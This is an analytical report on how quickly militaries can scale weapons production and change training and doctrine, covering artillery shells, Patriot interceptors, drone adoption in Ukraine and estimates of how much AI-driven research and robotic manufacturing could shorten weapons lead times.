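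Reducer output could probably rise 10 to 30 times in an emergency, but only after some delay. This is one reason the two methods give different answers for humanoids. Past growth rates suggest 10 to 30 million a year by the end of 2030, while based on factories and components, 1.5 to 3 million is clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million is plausible.

Drones are easier to scale up because they need no reducers or large purpose-built factories. Propellers and possibly chips would eventually limit their production. Missiles are probably harder to scale up than any of these robots, since they need rocket motors and seekers that have no large civilian market.

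### How long would it take to build a fleet?

Suppose a country wants 15,000 attack drones and makes 1,000 in the first year. If output doubles every year, it makes 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 in the next three years, which brings the total to 15,000 after four years.

Now suppose output can't grow until a new factory opens in two years. The country makes 2,000 drones while it waits and still needs 13,000 more. Making those takes another three years and nine months, so the fleet is ready after five years and nine months. The table shows the total time in years for three growth rates, of which the first is the rate for drones in the Epoch study and the last is the rate for American fighters.

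| Yearly multiplier | No delay | Nine-month delay | Two-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.32 | 6.3 | 6.9 | 7.9 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 4.7 | 5.8 |
| 2.8 | 3.2 | 3.9 | 5.1 |

A country that builds its factory in nine months and then doubles its output each year finishes before one that takes two years to build its factory and then multiplies its output by 2.8 each year. Faster growth also makes the factory delay a larger share of the total time.

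### Artillery shells since 2022

After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the US Army set out to raise production of 155 mm shells from about 14,000 a month to 100,000 by October 2025. By March 2026 it had reached 36,000, according to a Pentagon inspector general's report described in Breaking Defense's *Army well short of 155mm ammo production goal* (2026). Production therefore grew by a factor of about 1.3 a year, well below the 1.7 that Denain and Rivière give for the United States and Europe together.

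A shell begins as a hollow metal body, which one factory forges and another fills with explosive. Four plants were supposed to make the bodies:

| Plant | Planned bodies a month | Actual, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scranton, Pennsylvania | 35,000 | 15,000 |
| Wilkes-Barre, Pennsylvania | 21,000 | 21,000 |
| Ingersoll, Canada | 15,000 | About 10,000 |
| Mesquite, Texas | 30,000 | 0 |

Army Times' *Manufacturing woes hamper US 155 mm ammo production* (2026) reports that the inspector general called the metal bodies "the limiting factor" for reaching 100,000 shells a month. But the plants were already making about 46,000 bodies a month, compared with 36,000 finished shells, so filling the bodies may have been holding up production in March too.

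The supply of shell bodies will matter more from now on. The Army expects to be able to fill 140,000 shells a month by December 2027, according to *New $500M Artillery Shell Plant Failed To Produce Any 155mm Parts* (Altman, 2026). Without the Mesquite plant, the other three plants would supply only 71,000 bodies a month, even if they met all their targets.

Deliveries of newer ammunition can fall even further behind schedule. *Production delays snag the US Army’s new 120mm tank shell* (Peck, 2026) reports that by late 2026 the Army had received only 1.5 per cent of the M1147 tank shells due between 2021 and 2026.

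### Missiles since the war with Iran

In early 2026 the United States used more than 1,000 Patriot interceptors, missiles that shoot down aircraft and other missiles, in a 39-day air campaign against Iran. It received only 172 new ones in the 2026 fiscal year, according to CSIS figures in Axios' *Iran war drives multi-year missile defense gap* (2026). Task & Purpose's *It could take the US military 3 years to restock* reports CSIS estimates that the American stock fell from 2,330 to about 800 and would take a little over three years to recover.

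| Missile | Recent output a year | Planned output a year |
|---|---|---|
| PAC-3 MSE, the newest Patriot interceptor | 620 | 2,000 |
| THAAD, a longer-range interceptor | 48 to 96 | 400 |
| Tomahawk cruise missile | Under 200 | More than 1,000 |

Lockheed Martin delivered 620 PAC-3 MSE interceptors in 2025, over 60 per cent more than two years earlier (Lockheed Martin, 2026). It could do this partly because it had begun spending its own money on the expansion almost two years before it had a contract, according to Lockheed Martin (2025). The company had planned to make 750 a year by 2027 (Shephard, *Lockheed’s deal to triple PAC-3 MSE production opens doors to portfolio boost*), but it now aims for a capacity of about 2,000 a year by the end of 2030. That would take growth of about 26 per cent a year, roughly the rate of the previous two years. The plan is therefore believable, but the growth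 would be far slower than wartime growth in the 1940s.

It is too early to say whether output since the war is on schedule. Sales in Lockheed's missile business rose 24 per cent in the quarter to late September, which BNN Bloomberg's *Lockheed lifts annual forecast as missile, jet production ramps up* (2026) attributes to higher PAC-3 and THAAD production, but sales are only a rough guide to the number of missiles produced. The Pentagon gave its contractors 21 days to send plans for faster production, but Oliverio's *The Pentagon asked industry how fast it could make more weapons* (2026) found that it had kept the answers private.

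Final assembly is probably not the main bottleneck for the PAC-3. In theory, Lockheed could make 2,000 a year with its existing tools by adding shifts. Park notes that reaching such a rate would require hiring people and resolving shortages among suppliers.

Solid rocket motors are among the parts likely to run short. Workers fill a casing with propellant, which has to harden without cracks or gaps, so production requires specialised equipment and careful inspection. *Arsenal of Procrastination* (Ruhe and Cicurel, 2026), a report for the Washington think tank JINSA, warns that a shortage of motors, seekers or specialised electronics can hold up an otherwise finished interceptor. Often only one company is approved to make a given part, and approving a second can take years of testing.

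Lockheed's suppliers are expanding too. L3Harris, which makes rocket motors, received a $4.7 billion deal to help raise interceptor output (Giangreco, 2026, *L3Harris gets $4.7 billion deal to help boost Patriot interceptor production*). Boeing has a contract to make more seekers (Australian Defence Magazine, 2026, *Boeing to accelerate PAC-3 MSE seeker output*).

Skilled workers are harder to find for building missiles than Denain and Rivière expect them to be for building robots. Ruhe and Cicurel point out that assembling a PAC-3 still requires precise handwork by welders, electricians and machinists, who can take years to train. Lockheed Martin (2026) plans to triple capacity while increasing jobs from 1,200 to about 1,850, so each worker would have to produce almost twice as much. Learning alone would probably not achieve that by 2030, because on the 20 per cent curve above it would take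 more than eight times the total output so far. Much of the gain would therefore have to come from better machinery.

Analysts disagree about whether money is still a constraint. Park writes that "the problem today isn't money; it's time". Ruhe and Cicurel argue that Congress has still not provided the steady funding that companies want before they build new plants. In the 2026 fiscal year the Pentagon bought 341 PAC-3s, although one shift could make 650. GAO has also warned that the Pentagon has no overall plan linking production and funding to what the forces need (Peck 2026, *Pentagon lacks ‘overarching plan’ for munitions production, watchdog warns*).

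Past orders made a large difference to how quickly stocks can recover. The United States used roughly 1,000 Tomahawks and 1,100 JASSMs against Iran. Over the previous decade, it had bought an average of 86 Tomahawks and almost 500 JASSMs a year. Park expects the JASSM stock to recover within about a year and the Tomahawk stock only in late 2030. More money in 2026 cannot quickly make up for the earlier shortfall in Tomahawk orders, but steadier spending in previous years would have avoided much of the delay.

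### Is it faster to convert a factory or build one?

In the West, converting an existing factory is usually faster than building a new one. Denain and Rivière estimate that an American car plant could switch to making robots in 6 to 10 months, and cite a Ford plant in Louisville that changed from petrol to electric vehicles in 8 to 10 months. Conversion saves little time in China, where a new factory can be ready almost as soon.

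Munitions makers are expanding existing plants and building new ones. Lockheed is spending $300 million to expand its missile plant in Grand Prairie, Texas (Scanlon, *Lockheed invests $300M in Texas plant to feed missile surge*, 2026). It is also building a plant for THAAD interceptors in Alabama (Lockheed Martin, *Second Quarter Highlights*, 2026).

New plants can lose a lot of time before construction starts. In August 2025, the Army awarded a $635 million contract for a new shell-filling plant in Iowa (Chambers 2025, *Army invests $635M in cutting-edge artillery ammunition production facility*), but it did not break ground until 11 months later (Chambers 2026, *Army breaks ground on state-of-the-art ammunition plant in Iowa*). Existing plants have problems too. The Scranton plant was making fewer than half of its planned shell bodies because it had trouble upgrading its equipment.

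The Mesquite plant opened in May 2024, only 18 months after the contract, which is fast for a Western factory. The Army had accepted a proposal to adapt available machinery for the older M107 shell to make the longer, heavier M795, because ordering new equipment seemed slower. Almost two years after the plant opened, and after the Army had spent $469 million, it had not made a single acceptable part. Altman cites a Bloomberg report that the plant's owner, General Dynamics, will spend $200 million of its own money and replace the machinery.

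The Army might have done better to use the machines for the M107 and accept its shorter range, although the machines might have failed at that too. Changing the weapon to suit the plant, as Junkers did with the Jumo 004, can be safer than using the plant to make an unfamiliar weapon.

Lockheed is trying something similar with a simpler PAC-3 called ACE. Sprenger (2026) reports in *Lockheed eyes fresh PAC-3 interceptor production options for Ukraine, Europe* that ACE will have a simpler rocket motor and an exploding warhead, so it won't have to hit its target directly, and that it should cost half as much as the MSE. A Lockheed executive suggested that production in Ukraine might start with ACE, perhaps after a safer country had set up the first factory and supply chain. ACE is meant for easier targets, so it can't fully replace the MSE. Lockheed announced its development only in summer 2026,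 and the missile will need its own tests before it can relieve the shortage.

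## How long do training and doctrine take to change?

People can usually learn to use a new weapon within weeks or months, and a new unit can be ready to fight in about a year. Changing the way a whole force organises itself and fights takes much longer, often more than a decade in peacetime. Probably only one to three years of that is spent on learning that requires exercises or combat. Most of the rest is due to habit, career interests and a lack of urgency.

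### Individuals, units and whole forces

A pilot has to learn to fly a new aircraft, and the squadron then has to practise as a unit, with its mechanics and controllers. The air force also has to decide what the aircraft is for, who commands it and which older jobs to give up.

| Training | Second World War | Recent |
|---|---|---|
| Combat pilot | About seven months of American flight school, then a few months on a combat aircraft | About two years before joining an American fighter squadron |
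| Aircraft mechanic | About four months for the basic American course | Months for the basic course, then several years before supervising others |
| Drone pilot | Not applicable | Two days to three weeks for American courses on small drones, about three months in Ukraine, at least a year for larger US Army drones |
| New unit | About ten months for an American division | At least 15 months for Ukraine's first F-16s |

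Individual training took about four of the American division's ten months. The division spent the rest practicing in larger and larger groups, ending with exercises that combined infantry, artillery and other arms.

Leaders were harder to find than recruits. The US Army's enlisted strength rose from about 269,000 in 1940 to 1.46 million in 1941 and 8.27 million in 1945, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Supplying the Manpower That America's National Security Strategy Demands*. But the Army had only 15,000 officers before the war, too few to lead these new soldiers well.

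The figures for drones and F-16s come from *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment think tank. The United States agreed in May 2023 to send F-16s to Ukraine, and some of Ukraine's best pilots soon began training. The first jets arrived in August 2024, but Ukraine took several more months to fly them consistently and lost aircraft during that time in crashes linked to pilot error. Some of the delay was probably political, but even experienced pilots needed a long time to switch to a different aircraft.

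The short American drone courses may understate how long training takes. The US Army's course lasts three weeks, while Ukrainian soldiers say a pilot of a first-person-view drone needs about three months to become even minimally effective. A force can cut training further, as the Luftwaffe did for the Me 262, but it loses aircraft and people as a result.

### Money and organisation

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, thinks how fast a military innovation spreads depends on how much money and organisational change it requires. He set out this "adoption-capacity theory" in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). Organisational change is hardest when it disrupts a force's main task or lowers the status of its leading officers. Guided bombs, for example, threatened to lower the status of American fighter pilots.

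Aircraft carriers cost a lot of money and require navies to change how they train and fight. The Royal Navy invented them, but its admirals were committed to battleships and at first used carrier aircraft mainly as spotters for the battleships. The American and Japanese navies were less committed to battleships and realised that carriers could attack on their own. The Soviet Union tried for decades to learn carrier warfare and failed. In 2018 Horowitz judged that China's navy, after two decades of work, was only starting to become competent at it.

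The Army had to train special teams to assemble the early American nuclear bombs. Horowitz's classification of nuclear weapons as expensive but organisationally easy to adopt is therefore only partly true of that arsenal.

The theory's statistical evidence is weaker than these histories. Horowitz compared 233 terrorist groups and found that older ones were less likely to take up suicide bombing, supposedly because they were more set in their ways. Gilli and Gilli object in *Authors’ Response to Michael C. Horowitz* that he measured age from a group's founding to 2006, so a group that existed only in 1983 counts as 23 years old. He also treated every group that did not use suicide bombing as unable to adopt it, although some may not have wanted to. When Gilli and Gilli added a rough measure of motive, the organisational effect was no longer statistically significant in seven of nine tests.

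Horowitz replied that the founding date is what matters, because groups founded before the tactic appeared in 1981 should find it harder to adopt. This doesn't address whether those groups wanted to adopt it. Motive also complicates the evidence on weapons, since many navies without carriers have chosen submarines and anti-ship missiles instead. The Soviet case is better evidence because the navy wanted carriers and still failed. Gilli and Gilli themselves accept that organisation slows military innovation in general.

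### Careers and promotion

Stephen Rosen, a Harvard political scientist, argued in *Winning the Next War* (1994) that careers matter most in peacetime innovation. In his account, it begins when respected senior officers see that the world has changed and describe a new way to win. They then work out which new tasks this requires and create a path to promotion for young officers who are good at them. The US Navy did this for aviators, the Marine Corps for amphibious landings and the Army for helicopter units. When President Kennedy pressed the Army to take up counterinsurgency, the change did not last, because advising foreign troops did little for an officer's career.

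If the change is not secure until the young officers reach senior rank, it could take about 20 years, roughly the time an American officer takes to become a colonel.

War can speed up changes in training and doctrine. The US Navy changed its submarine tactics against Japan partly by replacing cautious commanders with younger, more aggressive ones. But *Winning the Next War* argues that wartime innovation usually comes late, because a force first has to work out what counts as success. The British Army saw the tank's full value only when it began to count how many lives were lost and how much manpower was used in an attack.

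Barry Posen, another political scientist, gives civilian leaders most of the credit for military innovation, according to *Contemporary American Military Innovation*, an article in Small Wars Journal. For British air defence, he emphasises civilian intervention in the late 1930s, but Rosen points out that the RAF had already built much of the warning and control system.

Both are partly right, since Tizard was a civilian but RAF officers carried out his interception trials. Britain built its radar control system in less than five years, which is a bigger problem for Rosen's theory because it shows that a force can sometimes change without waiting for a new generation of commanders.

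Promotion still matters. The US Army created a career track for AI officers in December 2025, but Captain Kyle Dotterrer, writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, reports that graduates of its AI Scholars programme are promoted less often than other officers. During the four-year programme, they miss the jobs and courses that promotion boards expect. Dotterrer was one of the first AI Scholars, so he has a stake in this, but Steckler reports the same problem.

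### Spreading a technology

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that countries gain more from widely adopting a general-purpose technology, such as electricity, than from inventing it. These technologies are useful in almost every industry but need many people with the skills to apply them.

*Honchoing AI in the Air Force* (Sweeney, 2025) makes a similar argument about the US Air Force. Sweeney wants AI engineers to work inside squadrons, where they can see which jobs waste people's time. An engineer might begin by automating schedules, then move on to fuel planning and eventually to in-flight advice. Sweeney also wants one senior AI leader to stay in post for six to ten years, which suggests roughly how long he expects the change to take.

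Nuclear weapons are the best counterexample. Two bombs and a few specially trained crews had an enormous effect in August 1945, when most of the American forces knew nothing about the weapon. Horowitz calls nuclear weapons a possible exception to the rule that a weapon's effect depends on how a military uses it. If AI-driven research produced another weapon that was decisive in tiny numbers, widespread skills would matter much less for it than for drones, software and most other weapons, where they would matter a great deal.

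### Drones and Army helicopters

Steckler sorts the barriers to autonomous drones into eight groups. He draws on his experience as a US Army aviation officer and on interviews with people in the Pentagon, the Ukrainian forces, defence companies and universities.

| Barrier | One of Steckler's examples |
|---|---|
| Technical problems | The best object-recognition models that fit on a small device perform about 30 per cent worse than laboratory versions |
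| Culture | Army aviators treated drones as assistants to their helicopters |
| Bureaucracy | Two separate offices managed the purchase of one small attack drone, the Switchblade |
| Politics | Congress repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring its Global Hawk drone |
| Industry | American drone makers depend on China for batteries and rare earth minerals |
| Testing | The Fire Scout drone helicopter first flew in 2013, but the Navy did not clear it for operations until 2019 |
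| Integration | A programme called Replicator supplied drones without guidance on how units should use them |
| Oversight | Pilots in Afghanistan sometimes waited up to an hour for permission to fire |

The cultural example began in Iraq in 2006, when an Army task force paired drones with Apache attack helicopters. The brigade's commander said that this raised the success rate of missions from 80 per cent to as much as 95 per cent. These figures may overstate the benefit, because the commander led the experiment himself and the missions may not have been comparable. Still, the results were promising enough to justify a serious follow-up.

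The Army began putting Apaches and Shadow drones under one command in 2014, mainly to make up for the loss of its old scout helicopters. But the Shadow took a long time to launch and could not fly in some wind and rain that Apaches could handle. Apache crews were too busy to deal with the Shadow's technical faults, and some units left their Shadows at home when they deployed. In 2016 the head of the Army's aviation centre warned that too many drones would mean "taking away from manned platforms".

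The Army was slow both to build on a good idea and to drop a bad version of it, keeping the programme going until 2025. Commanders gained more by reporting success than by admitting that the drone did not suit the job. Steckler's own squadron won an award as the best aviation battalion in 2021, partly for its commitment to the pairing.

Steckler does not estimate how many months each barrier adds, and some of his interviewees have a commercial interest in selling drones. His study is more useful for explaining delays than for predicting their length.

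### What would change in a war?

Steckler thinks a total war with a country such as China would lower most of the eight barriers. Political objections would probably fall first. Bureaucracy would speed up, and military culture would change once sticking to old methods began to get people killed. But industry would still lack some parts and cheap labour, the hardest technical problems might remain, and units would still have to learn to use the new weapons together.

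Ukraine's experience with drones supports much of this. Some senior leaders at first dismissed first-person-view drones as too crude, but demand from the front overcame their doubts. Ukraine cut the time for testing and approving a drone from one or two years to as little as two weeks. In February 2024, two years after Russia's full-scale invasion, President Zelensky ordered the creation of a separate military branch, the Unmanned Systems Forces. Ukraine trained over 50,000 drone pilots in 2025 and had more than 30 training centres for them by 2026.

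Ukraine adapted much faster than Rosen's theory of careers would suggest. But it had earlier experience to build on, because volunteers had flown reconnaissance drones against Russian-backed forces since 2014. Small drones are also cheap enough to crash during training, unlike submarines or jets.

A smaller war may not create enough pressure to change doctrine quickly. American soldiers were fighting insurgents in Afghanistan by 2001 and in Iraq by 2003, but the Army and Marine Corps took several years to start serious work on new counterinsurgency doctrine. The United States could adapt slowly because neither war threatened its survival.

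### How much of the delay is habit?

Training and doctrine took roughly one to two years to change in hurried cases, and 18 years or more in slow ones. The RAF spent two years on its interception trials, and the first American bomb-assembly team needed 15 months to reach a full exercise. Ukraine had a separate drone branch about two years after its soldiers began arming commercial drones in large numbers. But the US Air Force took 18 years after Vietnam to put guided bombs at the centre of its plans, and the US Army spent 19 years on helicopter-drone teams without making them work well.

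On these figures, the necessary learning takes about one to three years, and habit and low urgency can add more than 15 years. The estimate is uncertain because most of the fast cases involved narrower tasks, such as teaching controllers to direct fighters, which is simpler than reorganising an entire army.

The necessary learning is hard to speed up because some mistakes show up only in realistic conditions. F-16 pilots, for example, learned the limits of unguided bombing only in the Gulf War. In Ukraine, both sides learned to jam the radio links to drones, so many units switched to drones that trail a fibre-optic cable. An exercise might have revealed the need for these drones, but only if someone had played the enemy well enough.

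### The Autonomous Warfare Command

The Pentagon is now trying to make a similar change in peacetime. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026 to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. The command is meant to reach initial operational capability by 1 October 2027, according to a memo described in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

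The memo also required the Pentagon to give the services instructions on robotics careers by 4 December 2026 and to choose a commander by 7 January 2027. Each service will set up its own part of the command (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*). The Army has also ordered the creation of a Futures and Autonomous Systems Command (Scanlon, 2026, *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare*).

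The deadline is achievable for a headquarters. US Cyber Command reached initial capability in May 2010, 11 months after the defence secretary ordered it. But the 133 teams that do much of its work began forming only in 2013 and did not all reach full capability until May 2018. On that timetable, the new drone command could open on time but not have all its trained units until the mid-2030s. The drone command might be faster because small drones are easier to learn to use than many cyber tools.

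Congress must also authorise the command, although the memo says Hegseth can delegate existing powers if Congress does not act in time. Rosen would expect officers' careers to matter more than the headquarters. If drone specialists still lose out on promotion, the best ones will have good reason to do something else.

### Do autonomous weapons need less training?

Autonomous weapons would probably need fewer pilots but more skilled people in other roles. Software has a big advantage over people because it can be copied. Every new pilot has to learn to recognise a tank, but once one drone's software can do it, an update can give that ability to thousands of other drones.

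So far, AI guidance has reduced the skill a drone pilot needs, but each drone still needs at least one person to operate it. One Ukrainian company sells an AI guidance module for $300. Steckler cites an estimate that such navigation aids raise the share of drones that reach their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent.

The training time that autonomy saves would depend on how many people a force can train at once. Suppose a force needs one pilot for each of 10,000 drones, and the course takes three months. A school with room for 1,000 students would need 30 months to train them all. If autonomy let one supervisor handle 20 drones, the force would need only 500 people. Even if each supervisor trained for a year, the force would be ready 18 months sooner. But a school with room for all 10,000 pilots would finish in three months, so switching to supervisors would make training nine months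 longer.

Maintenance would still take many people. In Ukraine, the catapults that launch larger drones break after about 20 launches, and engineers spend hours making new AI software work with different airframes. Steckler expects larger fleets to need more engineers, mechanics, mission planners and commanders. These fleets would also need people to keep drones, crewed aircraft and artillery shells from colliding.

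Rules for using force could cause another delay. Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but leaves room to argue about what is appropriate. If a commander took an hour to approve each attack, a small drone with half an hour of battery life would run out of power while waiting. A commander could approve a type of target in advance, but would first need to know how often the software makes mistakes.

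In 2024, during fighting with Yemen's Houthi movement, the captain of an American warship delayed installing an AI update because of doubts about using it in combat. Dotterrer reports that the Pentagon now wants to deploy new commercial AI models within 30 days of their public release. That could get better software to crews much sooner, but it would leave them less time to learn when to trust it.

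## How much could AI-driven research shorten the lead time?

If AI made research almost instant and changed nothing else, a typical weapons programme would probably take about a third less time. To cut the time by two thirds or more, AI would also have to speed up testing, production and training. People who expect AI to transform warfare within a few years generally expect it to do so by running factories and controlling robots. Software could reach the field sooner than hardware, since nobody has to manufacture it.

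### Adding up the stages

When the stages of a programme follow one another, the new lead time is the sum of each stage's old length divided by its speed-up:

new lead time = research ÷ *r* + testing ÷ *t* + production ÷ *p* + training ÷ *c*

Each letter is how many times faster that stage becomes. Suppose a weapon takes 72 months, divided among the stages as in the second column of this table.

| Stage | Months now | Research 100 times faster | Testing and production also 2 times faster, training 1.5 times |
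|---|---|---|---|
| Research and design | 24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Testing | 12 | 12 | 6 |
| Production | 24 | 24 | 12 |
| Training | 12 | 12 | 8 |
| Total | 72 | About 48 | About 26 |

In this example, once research is 100 times faster, making it 1,000 times faster saves less than a week, while doubling the speed of production saves a year. The numbers are invented, but the same pattern holds for any programme with several stages. Computer engineers call it Amdahl's law.

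The 48-month figure assumes that AI speeds up all of the research, including the experiments. If experiments take half of the 24 months and go no faster, research still takes a year and the whole programme takes 60 months. On the other hand, AI would shorten part of the testing stage, because engineers spend much of it working out why something failed.

The formula overestimates the total time when stages overlap, as they often do. Suppose crews can train while the factory builds the weapons. The original programme then takes 60 months, because training fits within the 24 months of production. Research that is 100 times faster cuts this to about 36 months, a saving of 40 per cent instead of a third. With all the speed-ups in the last column, the programme takes about 18 months. Faster training doesn't contribute to that reduction, because production takes 12 months and training only 8. If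 production became ten times faster instead of two, training would finish last and the programme would take about 14 months.

### A century of military progress in a decade?

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superhuman AI could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological lead in the 1991 Gulf War, which he puts at 20 to 30 years. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to prepare its defences. The coalition had no clear advantage in numbers, yet it won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

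The war is good evidence that such a gap can be decisive, but we can learn little from it about how quickly a country could create one, because the coalition won with weapons it had already fielded and crews it had already trained. Its laser-guided bombs, for example, were first used in combat 23 years earlier.

Besides faster research, Aschenbrenner expects robots to take over manual labour, so that factories multiply and produce millions of interceptors and billions of drones. He admits that nobody knows the limits of science or how much friction would slow progress. But he argues that the advances need not be miraculous, because a lead of a few decades was enough in the 1991 Gulf War.

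Even so, fitting a century of progress into a decade would be difficult. Fielding each new generation of weapons ten times as quickly would mean cutting the 72-month programme to about seven months. If research were 100 times faster and production ten times faster, testing and training together would still have to shrink from 24 months to less than five.

A force could avoid much of this by skipping generations. An AI might work through four generations of a missile in simulation, and a factory would make only the last. If each generation takes 26 months to field, this would take just over two years, instead of almost nine to field all four in turn.

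Whether AI-driven research could skip generations of a weapon depends on how much designers learn from having each one in service. The Sparrow missile, for example, needed several models and some hard experience in combat before it worked well. Skipping generations seems more plausible when engineers already understand the weapon's physics and have measured the enemy's equipment. Completely new kinds of weapons, which Aschenbrenner considers the most important, would probably still need several rounds of use.

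### Could robots remove the production bottleneck?

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar examine the manufacturing side of the argument in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they call a rough research note. They expect production to speed up later than research, and more slowly at first. A company can run millions of copies of a powerful AI as soon as it has trained it, but making millions of humanoid robots would take years even after someone had developed a perfect one.

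In their first stage, people still do the manual work but AI tells them how. Workers might wear cameras and microphones so that AI could watch and advise them. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this would roughly double each worker's output. Better-run firms would triple output, and office workers moving into manual jobs would double it again. Together, these gains would multiply output by 12, which they round to about ten. In principle this could happen quite quickly, though regulation and people's ability to adapt would affect the pace.

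A tenfold rise in output is probably too high an estimate for weapons. The best firms are more productive partly because they have better workers, so multiplying the gain from better firms by the gain from better workers counts some of the improvement twice. Former office workers would also take time to learn skilled trades such as welding, even with good advice. Even a tenfold rise in output would not make a new weapon arrive ten times sooner, because someone still has to set up the factory.

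The next stage is robots that build more robots. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. Forethought estimates that it could double in about a year once AI can control robots as well as people control their own bodies. One of its two methods compares the value that American manufacturers add in a year with the value of their buildings and machines. The ratio is about a half, so factories that made only more factories would double in about two years. AI control might make them two to four times as productive. The doubling time would shorten further as robots became cheaper to make.

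Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, reaches a similar figure from much more detailed data in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). He used US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and companion tables that record the machines and buildings each industry needs. He calculated that a fully automated economy would double its output about once a year if it reinvested everything it made, even without any new technology.

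*The AI Industrial Explosion*, a longer study using the same method, gives the doubling time under increasingly realistic assumptions. Each row of this table keeps the assumptions from the rows above it.

| Assumption | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Labour is free, and factories run day and night with realistic stoppages | 10 months |
| Robots and computers cost money | 11 months |
| Mining costs more, and clean energy replaces fossil fuels | 12 months |
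| Buildings and equipment take time to deliver | 14 months |
| People consume part of the output | 26 months |

Binder's estimate uses the same method and nearly the same data, so the agreement between the two estimates is weak confirmation. Both also describe an economy already rebuilt for growth, in which machinery would make up about 17 per cent of output, compared with about 1 per cent in America today.

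Rebuilding the economy would take years. Binder thinks that if human-level AI arrived today, total output would take several years to double for the first time, and electricity generation would take about four. Robot production could go from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years. In the meantime, weapons makers and other investors would bid against one another for machine tools and construction workers, so weapons factories might at first expand more slowly than they do now, unless the government gave them priority.

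Robots could therefore greatly shorten production for weapons that enter it several years after AI learns to do all human work, but they would help much less with the first weapons that AI designs. In the nearer term, the components and factory-building times that Denain and Rivière studied are a better guide.

A growth rate also doesn't show how long a particular weapon would take to invent. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) argues that researchers have studied how capable AI might become but have hardly studied how hard specific technologies would be to build, even with abundant AI. It proposes picking one technology, specifying how many AI workers there are and what equipment they control, and then estimating how long they would take to build it. Epoch's researchers could think of only one public example, Binder's work on solar power. Most forecasts of whether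 AI will soon produce revolutionary weapons lack this kind of estimate.

### Would laboratories, test ranges and people hold things back?

Sean Lavelle, a US Navy engineering officer, argues in an article for West Point's Modern War Institute that skilled human thinking is now the scarcest resource at every step from an idea to a fielded weapon. If AI made it plentiful, he expects laboratories, test ranges, factories and combat data to become the scarce resources. An AI could propose a new material or engine, but a laboratory would still have to make and test it.

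Lavelle thinks AI could shorten military innovation from decades to weeks, and he wants the United States to build the missing capacity before that AI arrives. He suggests buying steady quantities of cheap weapons with short lives, which would keep factories busy and get them used to changing designs. The Pentagon could pay for these weapons with money it now spends on maintaining old equipment. He also wants satellite links that can carry data from any flight, patrol or submarine mission to an American data centre within seconds, so that AI designers don't work from outdated assumptions.

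These measures would speed up testing and production further, but a lead time of weeks still looks too short for most hardware. In the 72-month example, making research 100 times faster and the other stages ten times faster would cut the total to about five months.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, put more weight on how slowly people adopt new technology. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into products and getting people to use them. Factories took about 40 years to gain much from electricity because their owners had to rearrange buildings and jobs around electric motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, because organisations want evidence that a system is reliable. They leave military AI out of their analysis, but the US Air Force hesitated over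 guided bombs for 18 years after Vietnam, which fits their argument well.

Binder replies that slow adoption would at worst delay an industrial explosion. Nobody knows whether human-level AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050, he writes, so a few more years are "a rounding error". This is a fair answer to whether the explosion will eventually happen, but it doesn't help much here, because a few years can be most of a weapon's lead time. A stronger reply is that AI workers might spread quickly because they resemble newly hired skilled staff more than a new kind of machine. An office or a factory could give them existing jobs without reorganising first.

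Binder also considers what would happen if AI could do almost every task. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers from the other 19 could move to it, and output could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. This helps only with tasks that more workers can speed up. Extra workers can't make rocket propellant harden faster or shorten an engine's endurance test.

Much of the disagreement therefore depends on which tasks fill the later stages. If labour became cheap, machining, construction and paperwork would speed up much more than endurance tests. The speed of adoption depends heavily on urgency, and a country at war can adopt weapons drastically faster, as Ukraine did with drones.

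### Ways round the limits

AI might also save time by choosing weapons that avoid the slow stages, for example by designing for factories that already exist. An AI could check thousands of designs against the machines, materials and skills that suppliers have, and reject those that would need a new plant. This usually sacrifices some performance, as it did when Junkers took this approach with the Jumo 004. An AI that relied on suppliers' own descriptions of their equipment could also misjudge what a plant can do, as the US Army did at Mesquite.

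A country could also develop several designs at once, as the Manhattan Project and the proximity fuze programme did to deal with uncertainty. If each design has an independent 30 per cent chance of passing its tests, the chance that at least one of five passes is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 per cent. With AI, the extra designs would cost almost nothing.

Testing the five designs would still take money and range time. The 83 per cent figure also holds only if the designs fail for unrelated reasons. If one AI produced all five from the same faulty model of hot gas, they might all fail. Developing five designs mainly avoids the delay of starting again after a failure. It doesn't shorten any single test.

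Better management could save a lot of time in peacetime, when many delays have little to do with engineering. An AI could track every supplier, predict which parts will arrive late and point out when a programme is about to start with immature technology. An AI that compared every patrol report might have found the Mark 14 torpedo's faults much earlier, but officers didn't want to believe their own submarine crews and might not have believed the AI either.

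Finding a new use for a weapon that a force already owns avoids production. American crews did this when they bombed tanks through the 2003 sandstorm in Iraq. In the 72-month example, leaving out production and applying the other speed-ups cuts the lead time to about 14 months, and a small change in tactics would take much less. AI could search for such changes right away, so they may be among the first ways it affects a war.

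### Is software an exception?

Software mostly skips the production stage, because copying it takes almost no time. Without production, the 72-month example falls to 48 months, and to about 24 if research is also 100 times faster. The remaining time is spent on testing and training. An update that only makes a missile's guidance more accurate may need hardly any training.

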